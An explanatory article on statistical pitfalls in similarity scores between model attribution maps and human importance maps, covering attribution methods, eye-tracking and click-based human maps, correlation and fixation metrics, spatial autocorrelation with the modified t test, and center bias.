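# Statistical pitfalls in similarity scores between model and human attribution maps

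## How model maps and human maps are made and compared

An attribution map assigns each location in an image a number for how much it mattered to a model's output. Researchers can make a similar map for people, called a human importance map, from where they look, what they click on or which parts they rate as informative. Psychologists and computer scientists compare the two maps to learn whether a model that recognizes a dog relies on the parts of the picture that people use, such as the face, or on something else, such as the grass. They usually compute one similarity score per image and average the scores over many images.

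The similarity score is harder to interpret because neighboring pixels tend to have similar values, both kinds of map tend to be highest near the middle of the picture, and researchers blur most maps before comparing them. The strength of each effect depends on how the maps were made.

### Attribution maps

The simplest method is the input gradient. A classifier computes a score $S_c(I)$ for each class $c$, given an image $I$. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, approximated that score near a particular image $I_0$ by a linear function:

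$$S_c(I)\approx w^{\top}I+b,\qquad w=\left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Where the derivative $w$ is large, a small change to the pixel would have a large effect on the class score. A color image has three derivatives per pixel, one for each color channel, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest in absolute value. One backward pass through the network produces the whole map at the input's full resolution. Gradient maps are grainy because the derivative can change sharply from one pixel to the next. Guided backpropagation reduces the grain by setting negative gradients to zero as they pass back through the network, and SmoothGrad reduces it by averaging the maps from many copies of the image with random noise added.

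Class activation maps are much coarser. A convolutional network passes an image through layers of filters, and filter $k$ in a given layer produces a grid of activations $A^k$. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, weighted each grid in the last convolutional layer by the average gradient of the class score $y^c$ over its $Z$ cells, and then added the grids up:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^cA^k\Big)$$

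ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so only evidence in favor of the class remains. For VGG and AlexNet, two early and much-studied networks, the map is a 14 by 14 grid. It is enlarged to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which fills each new pixel with a weighted average of the nearest grid cells. For a 224 by 224 image, the enlarged map has 50,176 pixels computed from 196 numbers, so it is very smooth. The method is still in use, and *From Attribution to Action* (2025) uses it to explain a classifier.

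Zeiler and Fergus introduced the occlusion map, which needs no gradients, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). They covered one part of an image, ran the classifier again, recorded how its output changed, then moved the cover and repeated. The size of the cover and the step between positions set the map's resolution, and overlapping covers make neighboring values similar. Selvaraju and colleagues noted that Grad-CAM produces very similar maps with orders of magnitude less computation.

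Models that caption images offer a fourth kind of map. As such a model produces each word, its attention mechanism weights every patch of the image. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, trained four captioning models whose attention covers a 14 by 14 grid. They averaged the weights over all the words of a caption and enlarged the result to 256 by 256 pixels. They did the same for two large pretrained models, Molmo 7B-D (28 by 28) and Qwen3.5 9B (8 by 8). For Qwen, this turned 64 numbers into 65,536 pixels. Some models also compute many sets of attention weights in parallel, called heads. Where there was a choice, Christian and colleagues took the head that best matched human gaze and checked the choice on held-out images. The score therefore describes the most human-like head and may not represent the others.

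A newer approach makes maps from a model's answers rather than its internals. Zhang (2026), in *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked two models to point to the places they would examine in a scene, either to find an object or to remember the scene, and turned the points into maps. When the object was present, the search maps of one model, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, had an average correlation of 0.73 with those of people doing the same search. Maps that Zhang extracted from the same models' attention weights matched people's maps less well.

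A similarity score depends on the attribution method as well as the model, so one model can have several scores. Langlois, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Passive Attention in Artificial Neural Networks Predicts Human Visual Selectivity*, combined a range of older networks with a range of attribution methods. The kind of method explained 35.9 percent of the variance in agreement with people, the network's architecture 25.3 percent and its training images 1.5 percent.

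### Human importance maps

Eye tracking is the classic source of human maps. A tracker records fixations, the points where a viewer's gaze rests, and researchers replace each one with a small Gaussian whose width, σ, is conventionally one degree of visual angle. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, give two reasons for this width. One degree is roughly how much of the scene a person sees in sharp focus, and it allows for error in the tracker. In MIT300, a benchmark of 300 photographs that 39 people viewed for two seconds each, one degree is about 35 pixels. Each viewer makes only four to six fixations in that time, so the blur also helps estimate where a larger group might have looked. Christian and colleagues used a σ of 33.3 pixels and gave longer fixations more weight.

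Eye trackers are expensive to run at scale, so mouse-based methods replace them with a task anyone can do in a browser. In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) showed people a blurred picture with a question about it and had them sharpen regions by rubbing with the mouse. The results depended on what else people were given. Those who did not know the answer often stopped too soon. When asked to count players, for example, they would find two, answer "two" and never uncover the third. Those given the answer and the sharp original beside the blurred copy had to imagine what somebody else would need, and did worse. The best version of the task gave people the answer but only the blurred picture. A second group, who saw only the regions sharpened in that version, answered 78.7 percent of questions correctly, compared with 80.0 percent for people who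 saw the full image.

The largest collection of human maps comes from a game called ClickMe, described in *Learning What and Where to Attend* (Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues, 2018). Each player saw a photograph from ImageNet, the standard collection for training classifiers, with the name of the object above it. The player painted over the parts most useful for recognizing the object, and the brush left square "bubbles" 14 pixels wide. As the player painted, a neural network received only the painted regions, with each bubble enlarged to 21 pixels wide. The round ended when the network classified the object correctly or after seven seconds, and players earned more points for faster recognition. The 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 images, an average of between two and three per image. The value at a pixel is the share of players who painted it. When the object was an animal,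 players mostly painted its face.

Linsley and colleagues found no sign that players learned to mark what helped their network partner instead of what they themselves found useful. The 200 most frequent players got the network to the right answer no more often in the second half of their rounds than in the first. The team also tested the maps on other people, who had about half a second to decide whether a picture showed an animal. When ClickMe maps were used to choose the visible pixels, these viewers reached their best accuracy with 6 percent of the pixels showing. Before comparing maps, the team blurred them with a kernel 49 pixels wide.

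Human maps can also be made from ratings. Langlois and colleagues cut patches from a 12 by 12 grid over each image, had people rate how recognizable each patch was, and smoothed the ratings into a continuous map. They had six kinds of human map for the same 25 images, from ratings, eye movements, memory for locations and other tasks, and the correlations between kinds ranged from 0.14 to 0.86. A human map therefore depends on the task used to produce it, just as a model's map depends on the attribution method.

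### The scores

Write $P_i$ for the model's value at pixel $i$, $Q_i$ for the human value, and $\bar P$ and $\bar Q$ for the averages over all $n$ pixels. Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of values follow a straight line:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i(P_i-\bar P)(Q_i-\bar Q)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(P_i-\bar P)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i(Q_i-\bar Q)^2}}$$

Spearman correlation, $\rho$, is the Pearson correlation computed on ranks. The pixel with the lowest value gets rank 1, the next gets 2, and so on, with tied pixels sharing their average rank. Das and colleagues chose it because a trivial change to a model's settings can make its attention more peaked or diffuse without changing the order of the pixels.

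Intersection over union (IoU) first turns each map into a region by keeping the pixels above some threshold. If $A$ and $B$ are the two regions, then

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The two remaining scores use fixation points directly, with no blurring of the human data. Normalized scanpath saliency (NSS) rescales the model's map to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then averages it over the $N$ fixated pixels:

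$$\mathrm{NSS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{fixated}}\frac{P_i-\bar P}{\sigma_P}$$

Here $\sigma_P$ is the standard deviation of the map's values, not a blur width. Chance NSS is 0, and an NSS of 1 means that the values at fixated pixels average one standard deviation above the map's mean. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) treats the map as a detector of fixations. The curve plots the share of fixated pixels above a threshold against the share of other pixels above it, as the threshold drops from the map's highest value to its lowest. The area equals the probability that a random fixated pixel has a higher value than a random other pixel, with ties counting half, so chance is 0.5.

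A tiny example shows how far these scores can part. Let the model's map be $P$ and the human map $Q$:

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&2\\3&17&4\\5&6&7\end{pmatrix}\qquad Q=\begin{pmatrix}7&6&5\\4&17&3\\2&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The peaks coincide, and everything around them runs in opposite order. Both maps have mean 5 and a sum of squared deviations of 204.

- **Pearson.** The middle cell contributes 12 × 12 = 144 to the numerator and the other eight together contribute −24, so $r$ = 120/204 = 0.59.
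- **Spearman.** The ranks agree in the middle and differ elsewhere by 7, 5, 3, 1, 1, 3, 5 and 7. The squares of those differences add up to 168. With no ties, $\rho=1-6\cdot168/(9\cdot80)=-0.40$.
- **IoU.** Keep the cells above half the maximum and only the middle one survives in each map, so IoU = 1. Keep the top three cells of each map instead, and they share one cell out of five: IoU = 0.2.

Suppose also that people fixated twice, once in the middle and once in the top left corner. NSS is then 0.74, well above its chance level, while AUC is exactly 0.5. The example is contrived, but real maps also have a few high pixels and a large, nearly flat background. Pearson and NSS depend heavily on the peak. In most pictures, Spearman depends heavily on the order of the background pixels because there are so many of them.

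### Three claims from one score

Das and colleagues reported rank correlations of 0.000 between random maps and human maps, 0.246 to 0.264 between the attention maps of question-answering models and human maps, and 0.623 between one person's map and another's. Numbers like these can support three claims, each of which needs different evidence: that the models agree with people beyond chance, that one model is closer to people than another, and that a model has come a certain fraction of the way to the level of agreement between people.

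Whether two maps agree more than chance depends on the baseline used for chance. Model and human maps both tend to favor the middle of the image, so two of them can correlate even when they belong to different pictures. A baseline of random maps leaves out this correlation because random maps do not favor the middle. Smoothness widens the range of scores that unrelated maps get by chance, without changing their average. A significance test that treats every pixel of an enlarged map as an independent observation does not account for this wider range.

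A ranking of models can mislead even when every score is far above chance, because models differ in how spread out their maps are as well as in where the peaks fall. Christian and colleagues compared captioning models that wrote the caption with either an LSTM, an older recurrent design, or a Transformer, the design behind current language models. The LSTM models scored closer to human gaze, but their attention was almost uniform, spread over about 195 of the 196 patches, while human gaze was concentrated on the equivalent of 18 to 26. Spearman correlation uses only the rank order of the patches, so it ignores how small the differences between them are. The LSTM models also came out closer under five other scores, so ranks alone do not explain the result, but their maps were closer to human gaze in location and further from it in sharpness.

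Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, ranked 84 networks against ClickMe maps, using plain input gradients for all of them. Differences in attribution method therefore can't explain the ranking. But gradients can still be grainier in some networks than in others, and grain alone lowers the correlation with a smooth human map.

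Some studies report a model's score as a fraction of a human ceiling, which measures how well people's maps agree with each other. Fel and colleagues divided each model's correlation by the correlation between two halves of the pool of players, and the best ordinary network scored 38 percent. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, still use this scale, on which people score 1 by construction, to compare training objectives. Christian and colleagues divided by the average correlation between pairs of individuals, which was only 0.272 on one task and 0.248 on the other. Individual people's maps are noisy, so a ceiling based on pairs is low and percentages of it are high. On the second task, a fixed map of where people look on average, the same for every picture, reached 94 percent of the ceiling.

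The fraction also depends on which score is used. Bylinskii and colleagues estimated how well a single observer's fixations would score as a prediction of everyone else's, and how well those of an unlimited number of observers would score. For the same observer and images, the single observer's score is 53 percent of the way from chance to that limit by Pearson correlation, 50 percent by NSS and 71 percent by AUC.

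None of the three claims, even when sound, establishes that an attribution map is faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what drove the model's output. Langlois and colleagues found that maps from the guided-backpropagation family agreed with people best, at 0.51 on average against 0.27 for class activation maps. But Selvaraju and colleagues had pointed out that guided-backpropagation maps for different classes are nearly identical. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, for example, the map for "cat" looks much like the map for "dog". Such a map can match human gaze very well and still reveal little about why the model chose one answer over the other. Conversely, if a classifier recognizes cows by the pasture behind them, a faithful map will highlight the pasture and score badly against human maps.

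Faithfulness tests measure the model's response and need no human data. *Learn to Rank* (2026) compares attribution methods with the deletion test, which removes pixels in order of the importance the map assigns them and measures how steeply the class score drops. The insertion test adds pixels back in the same order and measures how steeply the score rises. In both tests, a steeper change counts in the map's favor.

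## Spatial autocorrelation: why pixels are not independent observations

Spatial autocorrelation is the tendency of nearby locations in a map to have similar values. In a smooth map, you can guess a pixel's value fairly well from the pixels around it. *Correlation and Spatial Autocorrelation* (Lee, 2017) describes the consequence as redundancy. Neighboring locations share part of their information, so a map contains less information than its number of pixels suggests. The usual significance test for a correlation does not account for this redundancy.

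### Moran's I

The standard measure of spatial autocorrelation is Moran's I:

$$I=\frac{n}{\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}}\cdot\frac{\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}(x_i-\bar x)(x_j-\bar x)}{\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)^2}$$

Here $x_i$ is the map's value at pixel $i$, and $w_{ij}$ is 1 if pixels $i$ and $j$ are neighbors and 0 if they are not. The formula resembles a Pearson correlation between a map and the same map one step away. Take two small maps, each with eight ones and eight zeros:

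$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\1&1&0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1&0\\0&1&0&1\\1&0&1&0\\0&1&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

A 4 by 4 grid has 24 pairs of cells that share an edge. In $A$, 20 of those pairs match and 4 differ. A matching pair contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and a differing pair contributes −0.25, for a total of 4. The sum of squared deviations is also 4, so $I$ = (16/24) × (4/4) = 0.67. In $B$ every pair differs, so $I$ = −1. If the sixteen values were in random order, $I$ would average −1/15, which is close to zero.

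$A$ and $B$ have the same mean and variance, so a statistic that ignores position cannot distinguish them. We can also choose which pixels count as neighbors. Setting $w_{ij}$ to 1 for pixels about ten steps apart, then twenty, and so on, shows how far the autocorrelation extends.

### Why unrelated smooth maps correlate

A heavily blurred map consists of a few dozen hills and valleys. If a hill in one map happens to lie over a hill in another, hundreds of pixels agree at once, and if it lies over a valley, hundreds disagree. The correlation between two such maps depends on a small number of coincidences, so it can be well above or below zero even when the maps are unrelated.

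The size of this effect follows from the definition of $r$. Let $x$ and $y$ be the two maps written as columns of $n$ numbers, with each map's mean already subtracted, so that

$$r=\frac{x^{\top}y}{\sqrt{x^{\top}x\;y^{\top}y}}$$

Suppose the maps are unrelated, and let $\Sigma_x$ and $\Sigma_y$ be their covariance matrices, which give the covariance between every two pixels of the same map. For a fixed $x$, the variance of the numerator is $x^{\top}\Sigma_y x$. Its average over all possible $x$ is $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_x\Sigma_y)$, where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. The square of the denominator averages $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_x\cdot\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_y$. Dividing the first average by the second gives a good approximation:

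$$\mathrm{var}(r)\approx\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_x\Sigma_y)}{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_x\cdot\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_y}$$

When all pixels of a map have the same variance, this becomes a sum over pairs of pixels, with $\rho_x(i,j)$ for the correlation between pixels $i$ and $j$ in the first map and $\rho_y(i,j)$ for the second:

$$\mathrm{var}(r)\approx\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\rho_x(i,j)\,\rho_y(i,j)$$

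Each pixel paired with itself contributes 1, and those $n$ terms alone give a variance of $1/n$, almost exactly the textbook value for independent observations. Any other pair adds to the variance if its two pixels are positively correlated in both maps.

Each extra term in the sum is a product of the two maps' autocorrelations, so the extra terms vanish if either map has none. Cliff, Novelli and colleagues (2020) make this point for time series in *Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence*. The same formula holds there with time points in place of pixels, and the ordinary test is valid if one series has no autocorrelation, however smooth the other is.

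For $n$ independent observations the variance of $r$ is $1/(n-1)$. Turning that around gives the effective sample size:

$$M=1+\frac{1}{\mathrm{var}(r)}$$

The effective sample size $M$ is the number of independent locations that would produce the same spread in $r$ as the autocorrelated pixels do. It is defined for a pair of maps, so the same map can have a different $M$ in each comparison.

### Two blurred noise maps

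Blurring two 224 by 224 arrays of independent random numbers with a Gaussian of σ = 10 pixels makes nearby pixels within each array correlated. The correlation between two pixels a distance $d$ apart is $\exp(-d^2/4\sigma^2)$, which is 0.78 at 10 pixels, 0.37 at 20 and 0.02 at 40.

When autocorrelation depends only on the offset $h$ between two pixels and the edges of the map are negligible, the double sum simplifies. Richardson (1989), in *Processus spatialement dépendants*, gives the limit for large maps:

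$$n\cdot\mathrm{var}(r)\;\to\;\sum_h\rho_x(h)\,\rho_y(h)$$

For the two noise maps, each product is $\exp(-|h|^2/2\sigma^2)$, and the sum over all offsets is very nearly the area under a two-dimensional Gaussian, $2\pi\sigma^2$, which is 628 when σ = 10. The 50,176 pixels are therefore equivalent to 50,176/628 ≈ 80 independent locations. The standard deviation of $r$ is 0.11, 25 times the 0.0045 given by the formula for independent pixels. Doubling σ to 20 quadruples the area and leaves about 20 locations.

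| Blur width σ | Effective locations | Standard deviation of $r$ | Size of $r$ needed for significance at the 5% level | Unrelated pairs that the ordinary test would call significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no blur | 50,176 | 0.0045 | 0.009 | 5% |
| 10 pixels | about 80 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 94% |
| 20 pixels | about 20 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 97% |

Suppose a model's map and a human map of one image correlate at $r$ = 0.3. If the 50,176 pixels were independent, the t statistic would be about 70, which is overwhelming evidence of a relationship. If both maps are as smooth as noise blurred with σ = 10, t is 2.8, which is still significant. At σ = 20, t is 1.4, and nearly one in five pairs of unrelated maps would show a correlation that large by chance.

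These figures assume that edges don't matter and that each map is stationary, meaning that the mean, the variance and the range of the autocorrelation are the same everywhere in the map. At σ = 20 the edges matter a little, because many pixels lie close to them. Accounting for the edges and for the subtraction of each map's mean lowers the standard deviation from 0.22 to between 0.20 and 0.21.

If the two maps have different blur widths $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$, the area becomes $4\pi\sigma_x^2\sigma_y^2/(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2)$, which depends mostly on the rougher map. Comparing noise blurred with σ = 2 to noise blurred with σ = 20 gives about 1,000 effective locations, and the standard deviation of $r$ is only 0.03. Comparing a grainy gradient map with a smooth human map is closer to this case, while comparing an enlarged Grad-CAM or attention map with the same human map is closer to the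 bottom row of the table.

### The modified t test

Real maps do not come with a known autocorrelation, so a test has to estimate it. Clifford, Richardson and Hémon published a way of doing so in 1989, in a paper that Richardson reprinted in full. They were epidemiologists and statisticians studying maps of disease, and wanted to know whether lung cancer in France followed smoking and industry. In terms of Moran's I, the procedure has five steps:

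1. Sort all ordered pairs of pixels into classes by the distance between them. Each pixel paired with itself forms a class of its own. The software described in SpatialPack's *Modified t test* uses 13 classes unless the user chooses otherwise.
2. For each class $k$, compute Moran's I for both maps, with $w_{ij}=1$ for the pairs in that class.
3. Estimate the variance of $r$ from these values, with $N_k$ for the number of pairs in class $k$: $\;\hat\sigma_r^2=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_k N_k\,I_x(k)\,I_y(k)$.
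4. Compute the effective sample size, $\hat M=1+1/\hat\sigma_r^2$.
5. Compute $t=r\sqrt{(\hat M-2)/(1-r^2)}$ and refer it to a t distribution with $\hat M-2$ degrees of freedom.

Lee works through a case with 50 locations and a correlation of 0.3. The ordinary test gives t = 2.18 and p = 0.034. If autocorrelation doubles the variance of $r$, the effective sample size is 26, t falls to 1.54 and p rises to 0.14.

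Many narrow classes make each estimate noisy, while a few wide ones lump together pairs of pixels with quite different correlations. In later simulations, Richardson and Clifford found that the false-positive rate held steady across different partitions and rose only when there were too few classes.

A further refinement came from Dutilleul (1993), in *Modifying the t-test for assessing the correlation between 2 spatial processes*. The 1989 test rests on an approximation, and Dutilleul worked out the variance of the sample covariance for a finite number of locations. In the notation of Osorio, Vallejos and Cuevas (2016), in *SpatialPack*, step 3 becomes

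$$\hat\sigma_r^2=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(B\hat\Sigma_xB\hat\Sigma_y)}{\mathrm{tr}(B\hat\Sigma_x)\,\mathrm{tr}(B\hat\Sigma_y)},\qquad B=\mathbf I_n-\tfrac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\top}$$

where $\mathbf I_n$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf 1$ a column of ones. Multiplying a map by $B$ subtracts its mean, so the formula accounts for the fact that the mean is an estimate from the same autocorrelated pixels. Dutilleul found the largest differences from the 1989 version when locations were few and autocorrelation was high, especially when it was positive in one map and negative in the other. For comparisons on a model's own 8 by 8 or 14 by 14 grid, the refinement is worth having.

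### What the simulations showed

Clifford, Richardson and Hémon tested their method on pairs of unrelated maps, where every significant result is a false positive. They used square grids 12, 16 and 20 cells wide and varied the correlation between adjacent cells from 0 to 0.8. For each combination they generated 500 pairs, then rotated and reflected one map of each pair to get 4,000 comparisons.

At a nominal level of 5 percent, the ordinary test gave too many false positives even when autocorrelation was low. When both maps were highly autocorrelated, between 25 and 55 percent of the unrelated pairs tested as significant. The modified t test's false positive rate stayed between 4.1 and 5.9 percent, even though the test consistently underestimated the variance slightly at the highest autocorrelations. A second set of simulations, with 82 irregularly spaced points at the administrative centers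 of French departments, gave similar results.

Those simulated maps had at most 400 cells. The ordinary test does worse on image-sized maps, as the table above shows, because each added pixel lowers the threshold for significance but adds little information. Enlarging a 14 by 14 attention map to 256 by 256 also makes the test less reliable, as does blurring. In brain imaging, Cliff and colleagues found that digital filtering, a routine step in preparing the recordings, raises the false-positive rate of standard tests. On real brain scans, a standard test of mutual information, another measure of dependence, gave false positives more than 80 percent of the time at a nominal rate of 5 percent.

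Some correlations remain significant after the correction. Across the 82 French locations, male lung cancer mortality correlated at 0.76 with cigarette sales, 0.63 with the share of men working in the metal industry and 0.28 with the share in textiles. The effective sample sizes were 15, 16 and 30, respectively. The correlations with cigarette sales and metalwork were still significant, at p = 0.001 and 0.01, but the textile correlation, which was significant at 0.01 under the ordinary test, no longer was.

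One can also estimate the effective sample size, $M$, by simulation. Northern Kentucky University's teaching module *Understanding Spatial Associations* describes how to generate thousands of unrelated pairs of variables with the same autocorrelation as the real data, correlate each pair, and compute $M$ from the variance of the correlations. For 87 districts of Glasgow, 5,000 simulated pairs gave an $M$ of about 44. An earlier analyst had reported a correlation of 0.245 between cancer mortality and poor housing in these districts. Using $M$ instead of 87 lowered the t statistic from 2.26 to 1.59, so the correlation was no longer significant.

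Another approach is to filter the autocorrelation out of the data and then apply the ordinary test. Statisticians call this prewhitening, and Student, who devised the t test, recommended a form of it in 1914. Cliff and colleagues found that prewhitening failed to control false positives in almost all the cases they tried. It also suits attribution maps poorly, because filtering out the smooth part of a map removes the broad regions that researchers usually want to compare.

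### The cost of the correction

Correcting the significance threshold for autocorrelation lowers power, the chance of detecting agreement that really exists. Bevilacqua, Vallejos and Velandia (2015), in *Assessing the significance of the correlation between the components*, simulated related pairs on an 18 by 18 grid. When the true correlation was 0.15, the modified t test detected it in 48 percent of pairs with one common type of autocorrelation. Their own test, which requires the analyst to specify a model of the autocorrelation, detected it in 78 percent. *Detecting Distributional Differences in Spatially Correlated Multivariate Data* (2026) describes a similar loss for a test that compares whole distributions instead of correlations. Autocorrelation hid small and moderate differences, which would have been reliably detectable only with a much larger area. An image has a fixed area, so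 studies of attribution maps need more images to recover the lost power.

Computing time is a smaller obstacle. Osorio and colleagues needed about five seconds for two 64 by 64 images on an ordinary desktop computer of the time. The work grows with the square of the number of pixels, so a pair of 224 by 224 maps would have taken about twelve minutes. Researchers can reduce this time by shrinking the maps first, which loses almost nothing if the maps are smooth. On a regular grid, they can also use a Fourier transform to compute the autocorrelation at every offset in one pass.

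### Skewed and uneven maps

The t distribution in the last step is correct for roughly Gaussian, stationary maps, but attribution maps are rarely either. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, and a map made from clicks is zero wherever nobody clicked, so the values are not Gaussian. The autocorrelation can also differ greatly between a map's flat background and the object, in which case the map is not stationary.

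Skewness alone may do little harm to the modified t test. Bevilacqua and colleagues also ran the test on unrelated maps whose values were squares of Gaussian numbers, which are very skewed. At the 5 percent level, it gave 3.7 percent false positives, which is slightly too cautious. On two kinds of less skewed maps, the rates were 4.7 and 5.4 percent.

Maps with only one or two features are a more serious problem. Suppose each of two unrelated maps contains a single Gaussian spot with σ = 20 at a random position in a 224 by 224 frame that wraps around to remove edge effects. Autocorrelation falls off with distance exactly as it does in the noise maps with σ = 20, and the standard deviation of $r$ is again 0.22, but the distribution of $r$ is very different. In most pairs the spots miss each other and $r$ is about −0.11, while in a few they overlap and $r$ is large. $r$ is significant under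 the modified t test whenever the centers are within about 34 pixels of each other. This happens in 7 percent of unrelated pairs, and every one of these false positives looks like agreement between the maps. A stricter threshold makes the relative error worse, since the false-positive rate is still 5 percent at a nominal 1 percent.

Viladomat and colleagues (2014) objected that the method was built for Gaussian fields, whereas smoothed data tend not to be Gaussian. They proposed a randomization test that compares the observed correlation with those from scrambled maps that keep the original's smoothness. *A General Method for Resampling Autocorrelated Spatial Data* (2024) applies another randomization test to nineteenth-century French social statistics, where a correlation of 0.41 between two variables was only moderately high for data so strongly autocorrelated.

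A single correlation also combines agreement at different scales, and no correction to its significance can separate the scales. Dutilleul, in *Spatial Statistics*, gives an example of two maps, each the sum of a fine-grained part and a smooth part. The fine-grained parts have a covariance of −0.5 and the smooth parts +0.5, so the covariance of the whole maps is zero. A model and a person could likewise agree about which side of the picture matters but disagree about the details, so that their similarity score is near zero.

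### One image and many images

Autocorrelation makes the correlation for one image less significant than it looks. It does not, by itself, raise the average correlation over many images. To see why, rescale each map to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and write $z^x_i$ and $z^y_i$ for the rescaled values at pixel $i$. Then $r$ is the average of $z^x_i z^y_i$ over all pixels. If the maps are unrelated, the expected value of each product is the product of the expected values:

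$$E[r]=\frac1n\sum_i E[z^x_i]\;E[z^y_i]$$

This formula does not include the correlation between neighboring pixels. $E[z^x_i]$ is the value at pixel $i$ of the rescaled map averaged over all images. If that average map is flat for either the model or people, the expected correlation is exactly zero, however smooth the individual maps are. It is positive only if the two average maps tend to be high in the same places, as when both favor the middle of the frame.

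Averaging over images also narrows the spread: for unrelated maps with σ = 10, the mean correlation over 100 images has a standard deviation of 0.011, a tenth of that for one image. A researcher who pooled the pixels of all 100 images and treated them as five million independent observations would calculate 0.00045, which is 25 times too small, the same factor as for a single image. The simplest remedy is to compute one score per image and treat the images as the observations. The scatter of those scores already includes the effect of autocorrelation, so an ordinary t test on them doesn't require estimating an effective sample size, provided the images are independent.

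Selection is the exception, because it turns a wide spread of scores into a high average. If a researcher computes ten unrelated maps for each image, for example from ten layers of a network, and keeps the one that correlates best with the human map, the average score will be about 0.17 at σ = 10 and 0.34 at σ = 20. Choosing one layer for the whole collection and then scoring it on new images avoids this inflation.

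Das and colleagues reported correlations of about 0.25 for question-answering models, averaged over many images. If we averaged the correlations of even 100 unrelated pairs of maps, all as smooth as noise blurred with σ = 20, the mean would rarely be more than 0.05 from zero. Smoothness therefore cannot explain their result, but a spatial pattern common to the models' maps and the human maps could explain some or all of it.

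## Center bias: agreement without looking at the image

Center bias is the tendency of maps to have high values near the middle of the image, whatever the image shows. It is the pattern that model maps and human maps most often share. Unlike smoothness, it raises the average similarity score when both kinds of map have it. Adding more images to a study makes the estimate of this average more precise but doesn't remove the inflation.

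### Where center bias comes from

People usually frame a photograph with its subject near the middle. Jia and Bruce (2020) suggest in *Revisiting Saliency Metrics* that this may be the main cause of center bias in gaze data. Viewers also tend to look at the middle of a picture first, wherever the subject is. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) treats framing and this viewing habit as the two primary causes.

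Eye-tracking experiments can add to center bias by having viewers start with their eyes on the middle of the screen. In *Center bias outperforms image salience but not semantics in accounting for attention*, Hayes and Henderson had viewers look at a central cross before each scene appeared, and excluded the first fixation of every trial because the cross had constrained it. Later fixations still favored the middle, so the starting position was not the only cause. By their measure, center bias was 18 percent weaker when people searched the scenes for small, randomly placed letters than when they memorized the scenes. The setting may also affect the bias. In *Human versus Computer Vision* (2026), 46 percent of the gaze recorded by webcams fell within a central circle with a radius of a quarter of the frame, compared with 67 percent in laboratory data.

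Maps that people make with a mouse have a milder center bias. Das and colleagues found one in their question-answering maps and attributed it to the questions. People had written the questions while looking at the pictures, so they would naturally ask about whatever was prominent in the middle.

Models pick up some center bias from their training photographs, which have the same framing, and some from their architecture. In a convolutional layer with 3 by 3 filters and a one-pixel border of zeros (padding), an interior pixel feeds nine positions in the next layer and a corner pixel only four. After two such layers, 81 routes lead out of the interior pixel and 25 out of the corner pixel. A gradient adds up the contributions of all the routes, so gradient maps tend to fade toward the border even in an untrained network. Vision transformers encode each patch's position, so they can learn that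 patches in the middle usually matter more.

A model's center bias can depend on its instructions. Zhang asked vision-language models to point to places in scenes without the target object. The points favored the middle when the models were told to view freely but not when they were told to search, while people's fixations favored the middle in both cases. A shared center bias therefore cannot have inflated the agreement between models and people in those searches, and the difference in bias may have lowered it.

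Center bias in human maps and center bias in model maps can have unrelated causes and still produce a correlation. For example, a fixation cross on a laboratory screen raises the middle of the human map relative to its edges, and padding in the network does the same to the model's map.

### How much correlation a shared center produces

Let $C$ be a fixed center map, for example a Gaussian hill in the middle of the frame. Rescale $C$, the model's map $P$ and the human map $Q$ to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each of the two maps then splits into a part that follows $C$ and a remainder:

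$$z^P=a\,C+\sqrt{1-a^2}\;U,\qquad z^Q=b\,C+\sqrt{1-b^2}\;V$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the correlations of the two maps with $C$. The remainders $U$ and $V$ also have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and neither correlates with $C$. Multiplying the two expressions and averaging over the pixels gives

$$r_{PQ}=ab+\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}\;r_{UV}$$

If the remainders are unrelated, $r_{UV}$ averages zero over many images, leaving only $ab$. Two maps that each correlate 0.42 with the center will then correlate 0.42 × 0.42 ≈ 0.18 with each other, although neither carries any information about what the other shows.

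Solving the same equation for $r_{UV}$ gives the partial correlation, which is the correlation between the two maps once the center map has been taken out of both:

$$r_{PQ\cdot C}=\frac{r_{PQ}-r_{PC}\,r_{QC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{PC}^2)(1-r_{QC}^2)}}$$

If the two maps correlate at 0.30 and each correlates at 0.42 with the center map $C$, their partial correlation is (0.30 − 0.18)/(1 − 0.18) ≈ 0.15, half the original score. Regressing each map linearly on $C$ and correlating the residuals gives the same number. The Spearman version converts all three maps to ranks first.

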